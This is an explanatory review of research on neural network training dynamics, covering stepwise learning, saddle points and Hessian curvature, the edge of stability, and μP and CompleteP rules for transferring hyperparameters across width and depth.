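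Their first task has four examples and three inputs. The class is the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, each 1 or −1, so a network needs a nonlinear rule to use them. The third input is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other, so a linear rule can solve the task with this input alone.

Two sets of gates can solve the task. The first has a pathway for each class, which learns at a speed determined by the length of the sum of the two inputs in that class. This length is 2Δ, because the exclusive-or parts cancel. The second has a pathway for each example, which learns at a speed determined by the length of a single input, √(2 + Δ²). The two lengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Above this value, the first set, which implements the linear rule, learns faster.

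Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden units from very small weights, and the networks' loss curves matched those of whichever gated network learned faster. For Δ between 0 and 0.82, the ReLU networks learned the nonlinear rule because it was faster to learn, even though a simpler linear rule would have worked.

In a larger task, networks learned the properties of objects in three contexts. One group of hidden units was on in every context, and three other groups were each on in two of the three. This arrangement reuses units and reduces the loss quickly. The method requires the weights to align with the data and the correlation matrices to share their singular vectors. Researchers also have to find the right gates, by reasoning about the task or by grouping the units of a ReLU network.

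### Steps in self-supervised image networks

Researchers have also seen clear steps in the loss in self-supervised learning on unlabelled images. A network receives two random crops of the same picture and learns to give them similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. To stop the network from giving every picture the same embedding, the Barlow Twins method pushes the matrix of correlations between the two crops' embeddings towards the identity matrix.

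Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linear version with a single weight matrix. Each dimension of the embedding contributes (1 − γs²)² to the loss, where s is the strength of the weights along one direction of the data and γ measures how similar the two crops are in that direction. From a small start s₀, the network learns this dimension at about

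t = −ln(s₀²γ)/(8γ),

and the loss falls by 1. For s₀ = 10⁻⁷, this is 4.0 if γ = 1 and 8.2 if γ = ½. Steps can therefore occur without depth, because this loss contains the weight matrix multiplied by itself. In a simulation with 500 pictures and ten embedding dimensions, the loss fell from 10 in steps of 1, as calculated.

They then trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on the STL-10 photographs. With small starting weights and a small learning rate, the steps were clear for Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. They did not immediately find steps with a fourth method, BYOL.

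With standard starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less distinct, but at any moment the network had largely learned some embedding dimensions and hardly begun others, with few in between. For Barlow Twins and VICReg, the dimensions seemed to appear a few at a time. The theory was less successful at predicting what the network learned. Predictions from the network's kernel at the start of training were poor, and even those from the kernel after training captured only a little over half of the space spanned by the learned embeddings.

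### Transformers and tasks with an order

Theorists often replace a transformer's attention with linear attention, which is easier to analyse. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* supports this choice by showing that shallow linear transformers trained on regression problems reproduce several prominent features of transformer training. In one such problem, the model reads input-output pairs generated by a linear rule that changes with every sequence, then predicts the output for a new input. The procedure of Kunin and colleagues predicts that the attention heads learn the principal directions of the inputs one at a time, starting with the direction of largest variance, and their simulations agreed with this prediction.

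In ordinary softmax attention, the weights that compute the scores interact with the weights that determine what each head passes on. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies stages in a task where some earlier positions matter more than others, and argues that training only part of the weights at a time would hide how the stages arise. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that the output weights separate before the attention weights move. It proves that a transformer learns its task if training updates the output weights first, then the attention weights, then the output weights again. The proof doesn't cover ordinary training, which updates all the weights together.

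Some tasks are learned in stages because one part of the solution depends on another. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂. A unit that computes (1 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² contains the terms 2w₁x₁ and 2w₁w₂x₁x₂. If both weights start small, w₁ can grow immediately to fit x₁. The gradient on w₂ from fitting x₁x₂ is proportional to w₁, so it is weak until the network has begun to learn x₁. If the target were x₁x₂ alone, both weights would have to grow together to escape from a saddle.

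Language has many such dependencies. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early large language model, on sentences from an artificial grammar. At first the transformers predicted the last token from the two before it. Their loss in this stage matched the value calculated for a predictor that can't distinguish genuine three-token phrases from chance combinations, so they had to learn this distinction to improve. Probes, simple models that read a network's internal activity, linked each stage to a hidden variable of the grammar.

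Matching loss levels are strong evidence about what the network computes in each stage, but they don't show that the network is near a saddle. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) fine-tuned versions of the language model Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights on planning problems. These models had already been trained on large amounts of text, so they did not start from small random weights, and the small-start theory can't apply to them directly. Their loss still fell in two stages, as it did for a small transformer trained from scratch, and all the failures occurred in the second stage.

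### Changes that the loss curve hides

A classifier's accuracy can change while its loss is flat. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained classifiers from very small weights and found that accuracy first rose, then collapsed, and recovered much later. Accuracy was lowest at about the time the loss began to fall noticeably. They saw this pattern in deep linear networks, in ReLU networks on MNIST and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

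The collapse in accuracy can be explained for linear networks with two weight matrices. Early in training, the output is tiny but roughly proportional to the whole target, so the correct class often gets the highest score. Then the strongest mode outgrows the others. If this mode alone ranks the classes badly, accuracy falls until the network learns the remaining modes. With larger starting weights, accuracy rose more steadily. A linear model with a single weight matrix showed no collapse.

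In ordinary language-model training, the total loss is mostly smooth. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) trained a small model five times and found no visible jump in the training or validation loss. But over the same period, the average length of the correctly spelled words in its output jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already suggested that a smooth loss can hide many abrupt changes, based on experiments with BERT.

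A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many steps at different times or of gradual improvements. To distinguish these, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss by example and by direction in the space of weights, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping by the ordinary loss separated the digit positions. Splitting by direction also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. The method also produced interpretable groups in English text.

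Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a loss curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a moment, so finding one doesn't establish that learning was abrupt. The stronger evidence is that the groups correspond to recognisable skills.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the shape of the loss surface instead. They estimated how quickly the volume of weights whose loss is at most x higher shrinks as x gets smaller. For a single weight w, the range of such weights shrinks like x^(1/2) if the loss is w² and like x^(1/4) if it is w⁴, so the exponent is smaller where the surface is flatter.

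They tracked this exponent in a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The exponent had brief plateaus, which they used to divide training into five stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow others, then common longer phrases, and then formed the attention heads that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Runs with other random initial weights had similar stages.

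These plateaus are in the estimated exponent, not in the loss, so they don't show that training passed near a sequence of saddles. The exponent is also defined only at local minima, but Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout training. They compared it with statistics of the Hessian in a second transformer, which had about 50,000 weights and was trained on regression problems. The Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

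## Measured curvature in networks during training

Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, and the plateaus around them, are the main obstacle to training deep networks. In 2014 they searched for critical points in real networks. Later measurements confirmed that loss surfaces have many flat directions and some that curve downward, but suggest that most of the slowness of ordinary training has other causes.

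### Newton's method and saddle points

Dauphin and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The networks had one hidden layer, although the appendix describes three-layer tanh networks for CIFAR-10. To find critical points, they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each Hessian eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. Near a critical point, the gradient along a direction with curvature λ is λx, where x is the displacement from the point. The Newton step is therefore −λx/λ = −x, which leads to the critical point whether λ is positive or negative. Because Newton's method converges to nearby saddle points as well as minima, it is poorly suited to minimising a loss but well suited to finding critical points of any index.

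"Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization" reports 200 searches for critical points on MNIST, half starting from noisy copies of weights that a network had reached during training and half from random weights. On CIFAR-10, the searches started from 100 trained networks. The critical points lay along a rising curve, with a higher index at a higher loss, as the random-function theory predicts. But the eigenvalues had a tall peak at zero instead of forming a semicircle, so the loss was nearly flat in many directions around each point.

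Dauphin and colleagues then developed the saddle-free Newton method, which moves away from saddle points by dividing the gradient by the absolute value of the curvature. For example, the function 5x² − 0.001y² has a saddle at the origin with curvatures 10 and −0.002. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent sets x to zero in one step but multiplies y by only 1.0002, so y takes about 3,500 steps to double. An ordinary Newton step sets both x and y to zero, which is the saddle. A saddle-free step sets x to zero and doubles y.

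Dividing the gradient by the absolute curvature also makes sense away from critical points. A linear approximation of the loss is reliable only while the second-order term is small. Dauphin and colleagues derived the rule by finding the step that lowers this approximation most while keeping an upper bound on the second-order term under a fixed limit. In larger networks they applied the rule only within a few hundred directions, because the full Hessian is too big to compute.

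Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0 on an autoencoder with seven hidden layers. Switching to the saddle-free method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. A small recurrent network that reads text one character at a time also improved after the switch, and its Hessian ended with fewer negative eigenvalues.

Escaping a plateau doesn't show what caused it. Dividing by the absolute curvature also speeds up movement in directions that curve gently upwards, as in a long shallow valley with no saddle. A damped Newton method, which adds a constant to every curvature to keep it positive, helped the recurrent network little. This suggests that negative curvature caused the plateau, but heavy damping also shortens the steps in flat directions.

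### Searches that stop in the wrong place

A Newton search can also stop where the gradient isn't zero. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, give an example with a single weight, f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3. But its curvature, 3x² − 6, is zero at x ≈ 1.41, where the slope has a local minimum of 3.3. A search that works by reducing the slope can settle there, although the function is still falling to the left. With many weights, the same thing happens wherever the gradient points in directions of zero curvature, and Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat.

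The search for critical points was first checked on a linear autoencoder, where theory gives all of them, and it found them. The check also showed that the stopping rule matters a lot, because accepting points where the gradient was merely small gave a relation between loss and index that was far from the correct one.

Frye and colleagues then ran 100 searches for critical points on an autoencoder with activation functions and two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 searches ended at likely critical points, while 28 ended in gradient-flat regions and 58 at points that were neither. Yet when they plotted index against loss for the flattest point of each search, they got the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The 14 likely critical points did not lie on this curve. They had the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero,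 and their index was low but above zero.

The random-function theory makes predictions about critical points, so a curve that also appears at other points can't confirm it. Dauphin and colleagues didn't report how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, and Frye and colleagues suspect that many of the points in that study were gradient-flat. Pennington and Bahri did report a threshold, but it falls in the middle of the gradient sizes that Frye and colleagues measured at false critical points. All these studies used tiny networks. Frye and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with size, because larger networks have more directions of zero curvature.

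The curve may still describe a real relationship, because for squared error, Pennington and Bahri's split of the Hessian links downward curvature to the size of the errors everywhere on the loss surface, not just at critical points.

### Straight lines through the loss surface

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, used a test that doesn't require finding critical points. They computed the loss along the straight line between a network's weights at the start and end of training. In seven kinds of model, the loss mostly fell smoothly along this line. The exceptions were a convolutional network, which had a low barrier near the start, and a generative model, which had a poor local minimum that the training path had stayed away from.

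Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out the two-weight example. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the loss falls from 0.49 to 0.28 at (0.5, 0.5) and to 0 at the end. It is flat near the saddle at the origin but never rises along the line. In further experiments, they followed the actual path of training and found no sign that local minima or saddle points had slowed it. They instead suspected noise in the gradients and poor conditioning, which means that the curvature is much larger in some directions than in others. They had only tested models that were known to train well.

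Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the test and found the smooth line only on MNIST, an easy task. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed on a plateau along the line until close to the end, and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it stayed there until the end. No training method could plausibly follow such a line. The actual path of training is curved, so a plateau along the straight line doesn't show that training encountered one.

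### A flat bulk and a few outliers

Other researchers measured the Hessian along the training path. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) computed it exactly for small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. After training, many of the Hessian's eigenvalues were at or near zero, and adding hidden units increased their number. Sagun, Evci and colleagues' *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) described the spectrum as a bulk centred near zero and a few large outliers whose size depends on the data. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) gave a method for networks with more than ten million weights. It estimates the distribution of eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors, so the full matrix never has to be stored.

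In the two-weight example, the zero eigenvalue on the curve vw = 1 comes from a symmetry, since making v larger and w smaller in proportion leaves the output unchanged. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that approximate symmetries produce the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues in real networks. Sagun and colleagues concluded that the usual picture of separate basins, each with its own minimum, may be misleading. With so many flat directions, the low parts of the loss surface can be connected.

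Some eigenvalues remain slightly negative even late in training, but this doesn't necessarily mean that training ends at a saddle, because a point close to a minimum can also have a negative eigenvalue. At (1.05, 1.05) in the two-weight example, just past the curve of minima, the loss is only 0.005, and the eigenvalues are 2.31 and −0.10. The negative eigenvalue shrinks to zero as the error does. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts and measures a similar effect, in which the sum of the negative eigenvalues is proportional to the training loss.

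Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (*Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, 2019) studied how much training could gain from downward-curving directions. In a convolutional network with 3.3 million weights, they searched for the best step along each Hessian eigenvector they could compute. The largest individual gains came from downward-curving directions, but there were far more upward-curving directions, so these offered more in total. The gains available in the downward-curving directions did not shrink during training, which suggests that standard optimisers use them poorly.

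The results also count against the saddle-free rule, which uses a step of 1/|λ| in every direction. In upward-curving directions, the best step was close to 1/λ, as Newton's method assumes. In downward-curving directions, the best step had no clear relation to 1/|λ|. The quadratic approximation failed after a short distance in those directions, and they often curved upwards at other points in training. The computation covered only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, less than 0.01% of the total.

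Physicists have compared training with glasses, whose atoms rearrange more and more slowly without settling into an ordered state. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) found that training slows because the number of flat directions grows, and that the weights don't cross barriers. When the loss is close to zero, they drift along the bottom of the loss surface. Only networks with too few weights for the task showed typical glassy behaviour. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (2024), Kerr Winter and Janssen trained networks with added noise and found none of the trapping seen in glass particles. At low noise, they did see ageing, meaning that changes become slower the longer a run has lasted.

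### The edge of stability

The exact solutions for linear networks assume gradient flow. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) showed that this assumption fails at ordinary learning rates.

On the loss ½ax², with a > 0, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa, so x shrinks if a is below 2/η, and changes sign and grows at every step if a is above it. In a network, the quantity to compare with 2/η is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, known as the sharpness.

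Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on all the examples at once and found that the sharpness kept rising as long as it was below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. One network had two hidden layers and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. Training did not diverge, however. The sharpness stayed at the threshold or just above it, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell in the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

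A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability, but it makes training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable learning rate and 1,000 at a larger one. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier by gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a stable learning rate would have to be below 0.0009. Sharpness rose less in very wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

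In the two-weight example, a large learning rate leads to a flatter minimum. From (2, 0.1), gradient flow goes to the minimum at (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.5. At η = 0.5 the threshold is 4, so gradient descent can't settle there. It jumps back and forth across the curve of minima, and the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.42 in the first two steps. It then converges to about (1.57, 0.64), where the sharpness is 2.9. Gradient flow keeps v² − w² constant, but each jump shrinks it, which moves the weights towards flatter minima.

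The gradient-flow solutions are still useful while the sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the linear example with s = 3 and s = 1, an aligned and balanced network has a sharpness of 6 at the minimum, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it stays far below the threshold of 200. In nonlinear networks, gradient descent follows gradient flow closely until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and then takes a different path.

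The edge of stability could also explain slow training without involving saddles, because the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for all the others. If the sharpness is 200, η can't be much above 0.01, and at that rate the error along a direction with curvature 0.01 takes about 6,900 steps to halve. This is the poor conditioning that Goodfellow and colleagues suspected.

### The averaged path

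Why gradient descent survives at the edge was a puzzle, because the bowl calculation predicts that the oscillations will grow without limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build their answer on earlier work by Damian and others. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, at a distance x. The gradient they encounter is approximately

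∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is its gradient. Over many oscillations x averages to zero, so the middle term cancels out. But x² is never negative, so the last term remains, and following it downhill reduces the sharpness. Larger oscillations reduce it faster. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillations die down and it can rise again.

The central flow is a differential equation for the path with the oscillations averaged out. To derive it for a single oscillating direction, they require the sharpness to stay at 2/η, which leaves only one possible value for the average of x²:

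σ² = 2 ∇S·(−∇L) / |∇S|².

With this value, the central flow is gradient flow without the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow moved further away after the sharpness reached the threshold. The formula also predicted the size of the oscillations.

The derivation is informal and covers only training on all the examples at once. It also assumes that sharpness rises, which nobody has yet explained.

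### Language models

Measuring sharpness in a large language model takes a lot of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, found a substitute that takes less. They increase the learning rate for the next update until that update would raise the loss, and use 2 divided by that rate as the curvature. This needs only five or six evaluations of the loss.

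In saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, the curvature along the direction of the update fell quickly at first, then rose throughout pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a shorter second stage. The edge of stability would lead us to expect such a rise, because the learning rate η was falling for most of this time, which raises the threshold 2/η. However, measuring only along the update can miss sharper directions.

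Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured the largest and the most negative curvature. They examined more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 pre-training runs of models with 43 to 787 million weights, and adjusted the curvature for the step size AdamW gives each weight. Negative curvature persisted during training, but after the initial warm-up it was at most about a tenth as large as the largest positive curvature.

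To test for the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss around a saved state with a quadratic function, cancelled the negative curvature and simulated training at different learning rates. In many cases, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate or slightly below it but diverged slightly above it. This edge disappeared when the batches were small or the learning rate had dropped far enough. When they left the negative curvature in, the simulation diverged at every learning rate, although the real model trained stably. The real loss therefore can't keep curving downwards for long in the directions of negative curvature, which agrees with what Alain and colleagues saw in a much smaller network.

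One measurement seems to disagree. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues in an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion weights. They call this result only indicative, because they didn't know how the model was trained or on what data. They tested it on short passages from Wikipedia, and a model can have steep downhill directions on text it was never trained to fit even if it had none during training. Cai and colleagues also note that a Hessian computed from a small batch of examples tends to exaggerate negative curvature.

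Saddle points may matter more in quantization-aware training, which prepares a model to run with weights rounded to a few bits. *WinQ* (2026) reports that language models trained this way converge to points where the gradient is close to zero and the Hessian has more than one negative eigenvalue. Ordinary pre-training also produces negative eigenvalues, so the small gradient is stronger evidence that these models have stalled near a saddle.

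## Use of the theory in training large models

The clearest practical result of this research is a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets bigger. Developers can afford to train a large language model only a few times, so they can't use trial and error to find its best hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the variance of the starting weights. Testing them on a small model takes much less compute, but the best values are often wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 at widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results on the widest one.

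### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A linear network with one input, one output and n hidden units is enough to show the problem, and Yang and colleagues use it as their worked example. Its output is (a·b)x, where a lists the weights into the hidden units and b the weights out of them. The standard start draws the entries of a with variance 1 and those of b with variance 1/n, which gives the output a size of order one at any width. On an example with x = 1 and error e, a step of gradient descent adds ηeb to a and ηea to b. The new output is

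a·b + ηe(|a|² + |b|²) + η²e²(a·b).

Here |b|² is about 1 and |a|² is about n, so the step changes the output by about ηe(n + 1). With η = 0.1 and an error of 1, the output should change by 1, but it changes by about 10 at width 100 and about 1,000 at width 10,000.

Dividing the learning rate by n corrects the output but leaves the hidden units almost unchanged. Each unit's activity is its entry of a, which has a typical size of 1. The step now changes that entry by ηe/n times an entry of b, which is about 1/√n. At width 10,000, the change is one ten-millionth. Almost all the learning happens in b, so training is lazy.

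The maximal update parameterisation (μP) uses a learning rate of ηn for a and η/n for b, and draws the entries of b with variance 1/n² instead of 1/n. A step then changes each hidden activity by about ηe and the output by ηe(|a|²/n + n|b|²), which is about 2ηe, so neither change depends on n.

| Change after one step (η = 0.1, e = 1) | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, standard | 10 | 1,000 |
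| Output, standard with rate η/n | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output, μP | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hidden activity, standard | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Hidden activity, standard with rate η/n | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |
| Hidden activity, μP | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The conserved quantity from the exact solutions, here |a|² − |b|², explains the same difference. With the standard initialization at width n, it is about n − 1, so widening the network makes training lazier. μP is equivalent to gradient descent with a single learning rate η on the rescaled weights a/√n and b√n. These each have a squared length of about 1, so the conserved quantity is close to zero at any large width. If the output starts at zero and has to reach 1, gradient flow under μP changes the hidden activities by about 47% of their starting size, however wide the network is, while the standard initialization at width 1,000 changes them by about 0.003%.

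In deeper networks, the weights between hidden layers still start with variance 1/n, as in the random-matrix calculations for untrained networks. Those calculations describe the size of signals at the first step, and μP adds a condition on how much each layer changes afterwards.

Engineers train most language models with Adam or a relative of it. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so every weight moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. A hidden unit sums n weighted inputs, so if all n weights move by η in a coordinated way, the sum shifts by about ηn. μP therefore divides Adam's learning rate by n for hidden and output weights, but not for input weights, because the number of inputs stays fixed as the network widens. μP also changes the attention scores in transformers. Engineers usually divide the dot product of a query and a key, two vectors with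 d entries each, by √d, which is the right scale for unrelated random vectors. Training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot products grow like d, and μP divides by d instead.

### Copying settings from small models

Yang and colleagues proposed tuning a small model under μP and copying its hyperparameters to the large one. They tested this on a translation model with 40 million weights by tuning a version a quarter as wide. The same amount of computation allowed 64 trials on the small model or five on the full one. The small model's settings gave a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 from tuning the full model directly. When they copied settings under the standard parameterization, training diverged.

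Researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version of the language model BERT with 13 million weights, then copied the best settings to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline.

The largest test was on a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings on a copy with its width cut from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The final model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well as the published model of twice its size. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the rerun mistakenly used a different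 form of attention and the new model needed higher numerical precision after its training repeatedly diverged.

The method doesn't cover settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, because their best values also depend on the data. The best starting variance transferred poorly between models of different depths.

Nobody has fully explained why copying the best settings from a small model to a large one works. For copying to be useful, the small model must be wide enough that its best settings match the large model's, but it must still perform worse, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Yang and colleagues observed that the best settings converge with width much faster than the loss does, and left the reason as an open question. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes infinitely wide networks, whereas the width of real networks is much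 smaller than the number of training examples.

Two later results narrow the gap, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). In 2024 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss surface is very consistent across widths under μP. Sharpness limits the learning rate, so similar sharpness would allow similar learning rates. In 2026 Soufiane Hayou gave the first formal proof that settings transfer across width, though it covers only linear networks.

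### Scaling with depth

Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running signal. The sum of L blocks' outputs grows like √L if the outputs are random and unrelated, and like L if they are coordinated. Theorists therefore considered dividing each block's output by either √L or L.

Dividing each residual block's output by √L, where L is the number of blocks, keeps the signal of an untrained network at a constant size as depth grows. But training makes the blocks' changes line up, so Adam's learning rate for the weights inside them must also fall like 1/√L, or the learned changes would grow with depth. In a very deep network, each layer's weights then change so little that the layer behaves almost like its linear approximation. Dividing by L instead removes the need to lower the learning rate, and each layer still behaves nonlinearly.

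Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared the two rules in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. Only division by L kept the best learning rate and the best starting variance stable across depths. They call the recipe CompleteP. Yang and others had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that settings could not transfer across depth under either rule and that √L was the better choice in practice.

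Dey and colleagues then trained models with up to 1.9 billion weights, each on 20 tokens per weight. Compared with μP, which has no rule for depth, CompleteP saved about 12% of the computation for models with the best ratio of width to depth and 34% for models with 179 layers. Developers often make transformers about 100 times as wide as they are deep, but this ratio comes from experiments with the standard rules, under which deep models train badly. With CompleteP, a ratio of about 10 was still close to the best. The tests covered only dense models, in which every weight processes every token. Cerebras, an AI chip maker, led the work and ran it on its own machines.

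### A linear theory with ordinary random weights

The exact solutions for linear networks mostly require whitened inputs and specially prepared initial weights. Copying settings from narrow networks to wide ones is useful because wider networks should do better and the best learning rate should stay the same, but none of these solutions covers both effects. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derived a theory that covers both in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*. It assumes independent Gaussian initial weights, random training examples and gradient descent with finite steps. The numbers of inputs, hidden units and examples all go to infinity in fixed proportions.

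Dynamical mean field theory comes from the physics of spin glasses. It replaces the individual weights with a closed set of equations for averages over each layer. Some of the averages measure how similar a layer's signals are at two training steps, and others measure how a small disturbance at one step affects later steps.

Apart from noise in the targets, the test loss in the solution has three parts. The first would remain even after averaging the predictions of many networks trained on different data. The second comes from the random starting weights and includes a factor of the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden units, so it tends to shrink as the network widens. The third comes from the limited number of examples.

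Under μP, the theory predicts that wider networks learn faster and that the best learning rate barely changes with width. Under the scaling that leads to lazy training, the best rate rises with width, and wider networks can learn more slowly. Bordelon and Pehlevan simulated linear networks of different widths and depths, and the theory correctly predicted when the best learning rate transferred between networks and when it did not. They did not test nonlinear networks, so the evidence that real models behave this way comes from experiments like those of Yang and colleagues.

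The theory also gives learning speeds for data whose variance and target strength follow power laws, as they often do in natural data. For example, on a hard task where a lazy network's loss falls like t^(−0.5), the loss of a wide network in rich training falls like t^(−0.67). Cutting the loss tenfold then takes about 32 times as many steps instead of 100 times as many. The gain does not depend on depth.

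Residual linear networks show a limit of the approach. In the theory and the simulations, dividing each layer's contribution by √L was enough for the learning rate to transfer across depths, but this rule failed in the transformers of Dey and colleagues, whose co-authors include Bordelon and Pehlevan. A likely reason is that the rule makes each layer's weights change so little that a nonlinear layer's output becomes nearly linear in them. A linear layer's output is always linear in its weights, so linear networks don't show this problem. The transformers also differ in their optimiser and in having normalisation layers, which Bordelon and Pehlevan leave for future work.

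### Who uses the rules

Developers have used μP extensively for dense language models, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). Researchers have also tried it on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The paper cites findings that copying settings helps mainly early in training, and that the benefit lasts only if developers also adjust weight decay.

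Some recent papers report using the theory. *Byte Language Models* (2026) covers a family of models with 200 million to 3 billion weights. Half of the models take raw bytes as input instead of word fragments. The developers transferred settings across sizes with μP-style rules and took most of the initial values from nanochat, an open training project. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model that also uses μP, but its developers had not checked whether all their changes still help at larger scales. These small models don't show what the makers of the largest models do. For savings at the largest scale, Bordelon and Pehlevan cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

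### Is the theory useful?

In *Position*, Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues also base their case for solving linear models first on a "dynamical feedback principle", by which layers govern and amplify each other's growth. In the simplest case, the two-weight example, each weight sets how fast the other changes. Nam and colleagues argue that the principle also explains behaviour in nonlinear networks, including grokking, in which a network starts to handle new data long after it has fitted its training examples.

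μP is good evidence for this strategy, because the worked example behind rules for billion-weight transformers is a linear network with one hidden layer. The depth rule is evidence against relying on it alone.

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they count solvable models as one of five signs of this. The others are informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, theories of hyperparameters, and behaviour shared by very different networks. They concede that practitioners make little everyday use of theory, but respond to the objection that it is too primitive for language models by arguing that "local theories" of single components can be useful long before anyone explains a whole model.

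Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher who previously worked at the evaluator METR, reviewed their paper on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Chan found the applications weak and argued that the research had mostly led to more research explaining effects that engineers already knew. Chan considered the scaling rules the notable exception, but said that people could have found them by experiment or with simple toy models. Deep learning engineers had told Chan that the academic theory was not useful for their work on language models.

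Dey and colleagues describe empirical methods that normalise layer outputs and learning rates and arrive at the same width scaling as μP. Trial and error was less successful for depth, with some proposals resembling the √L rule and others the L rule. Researchers derived both rules from theory, which also explained how they differ, and then chose between them by experiment.

The objection about toy models counts against the long proofs behind μP. But the toy model is a solvable linear network, which is what Nam and colleagues recommend studying, so the objection also supports their recommendation.

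Engineers had a rule that doubling the batch size lets them double the learning rate. Theorists later explained this rule by treating gradient descent with random batches as a continuous process with noise. They then extended the argument to optimisers like Adam, where it implies that the learning rate should instead grow in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

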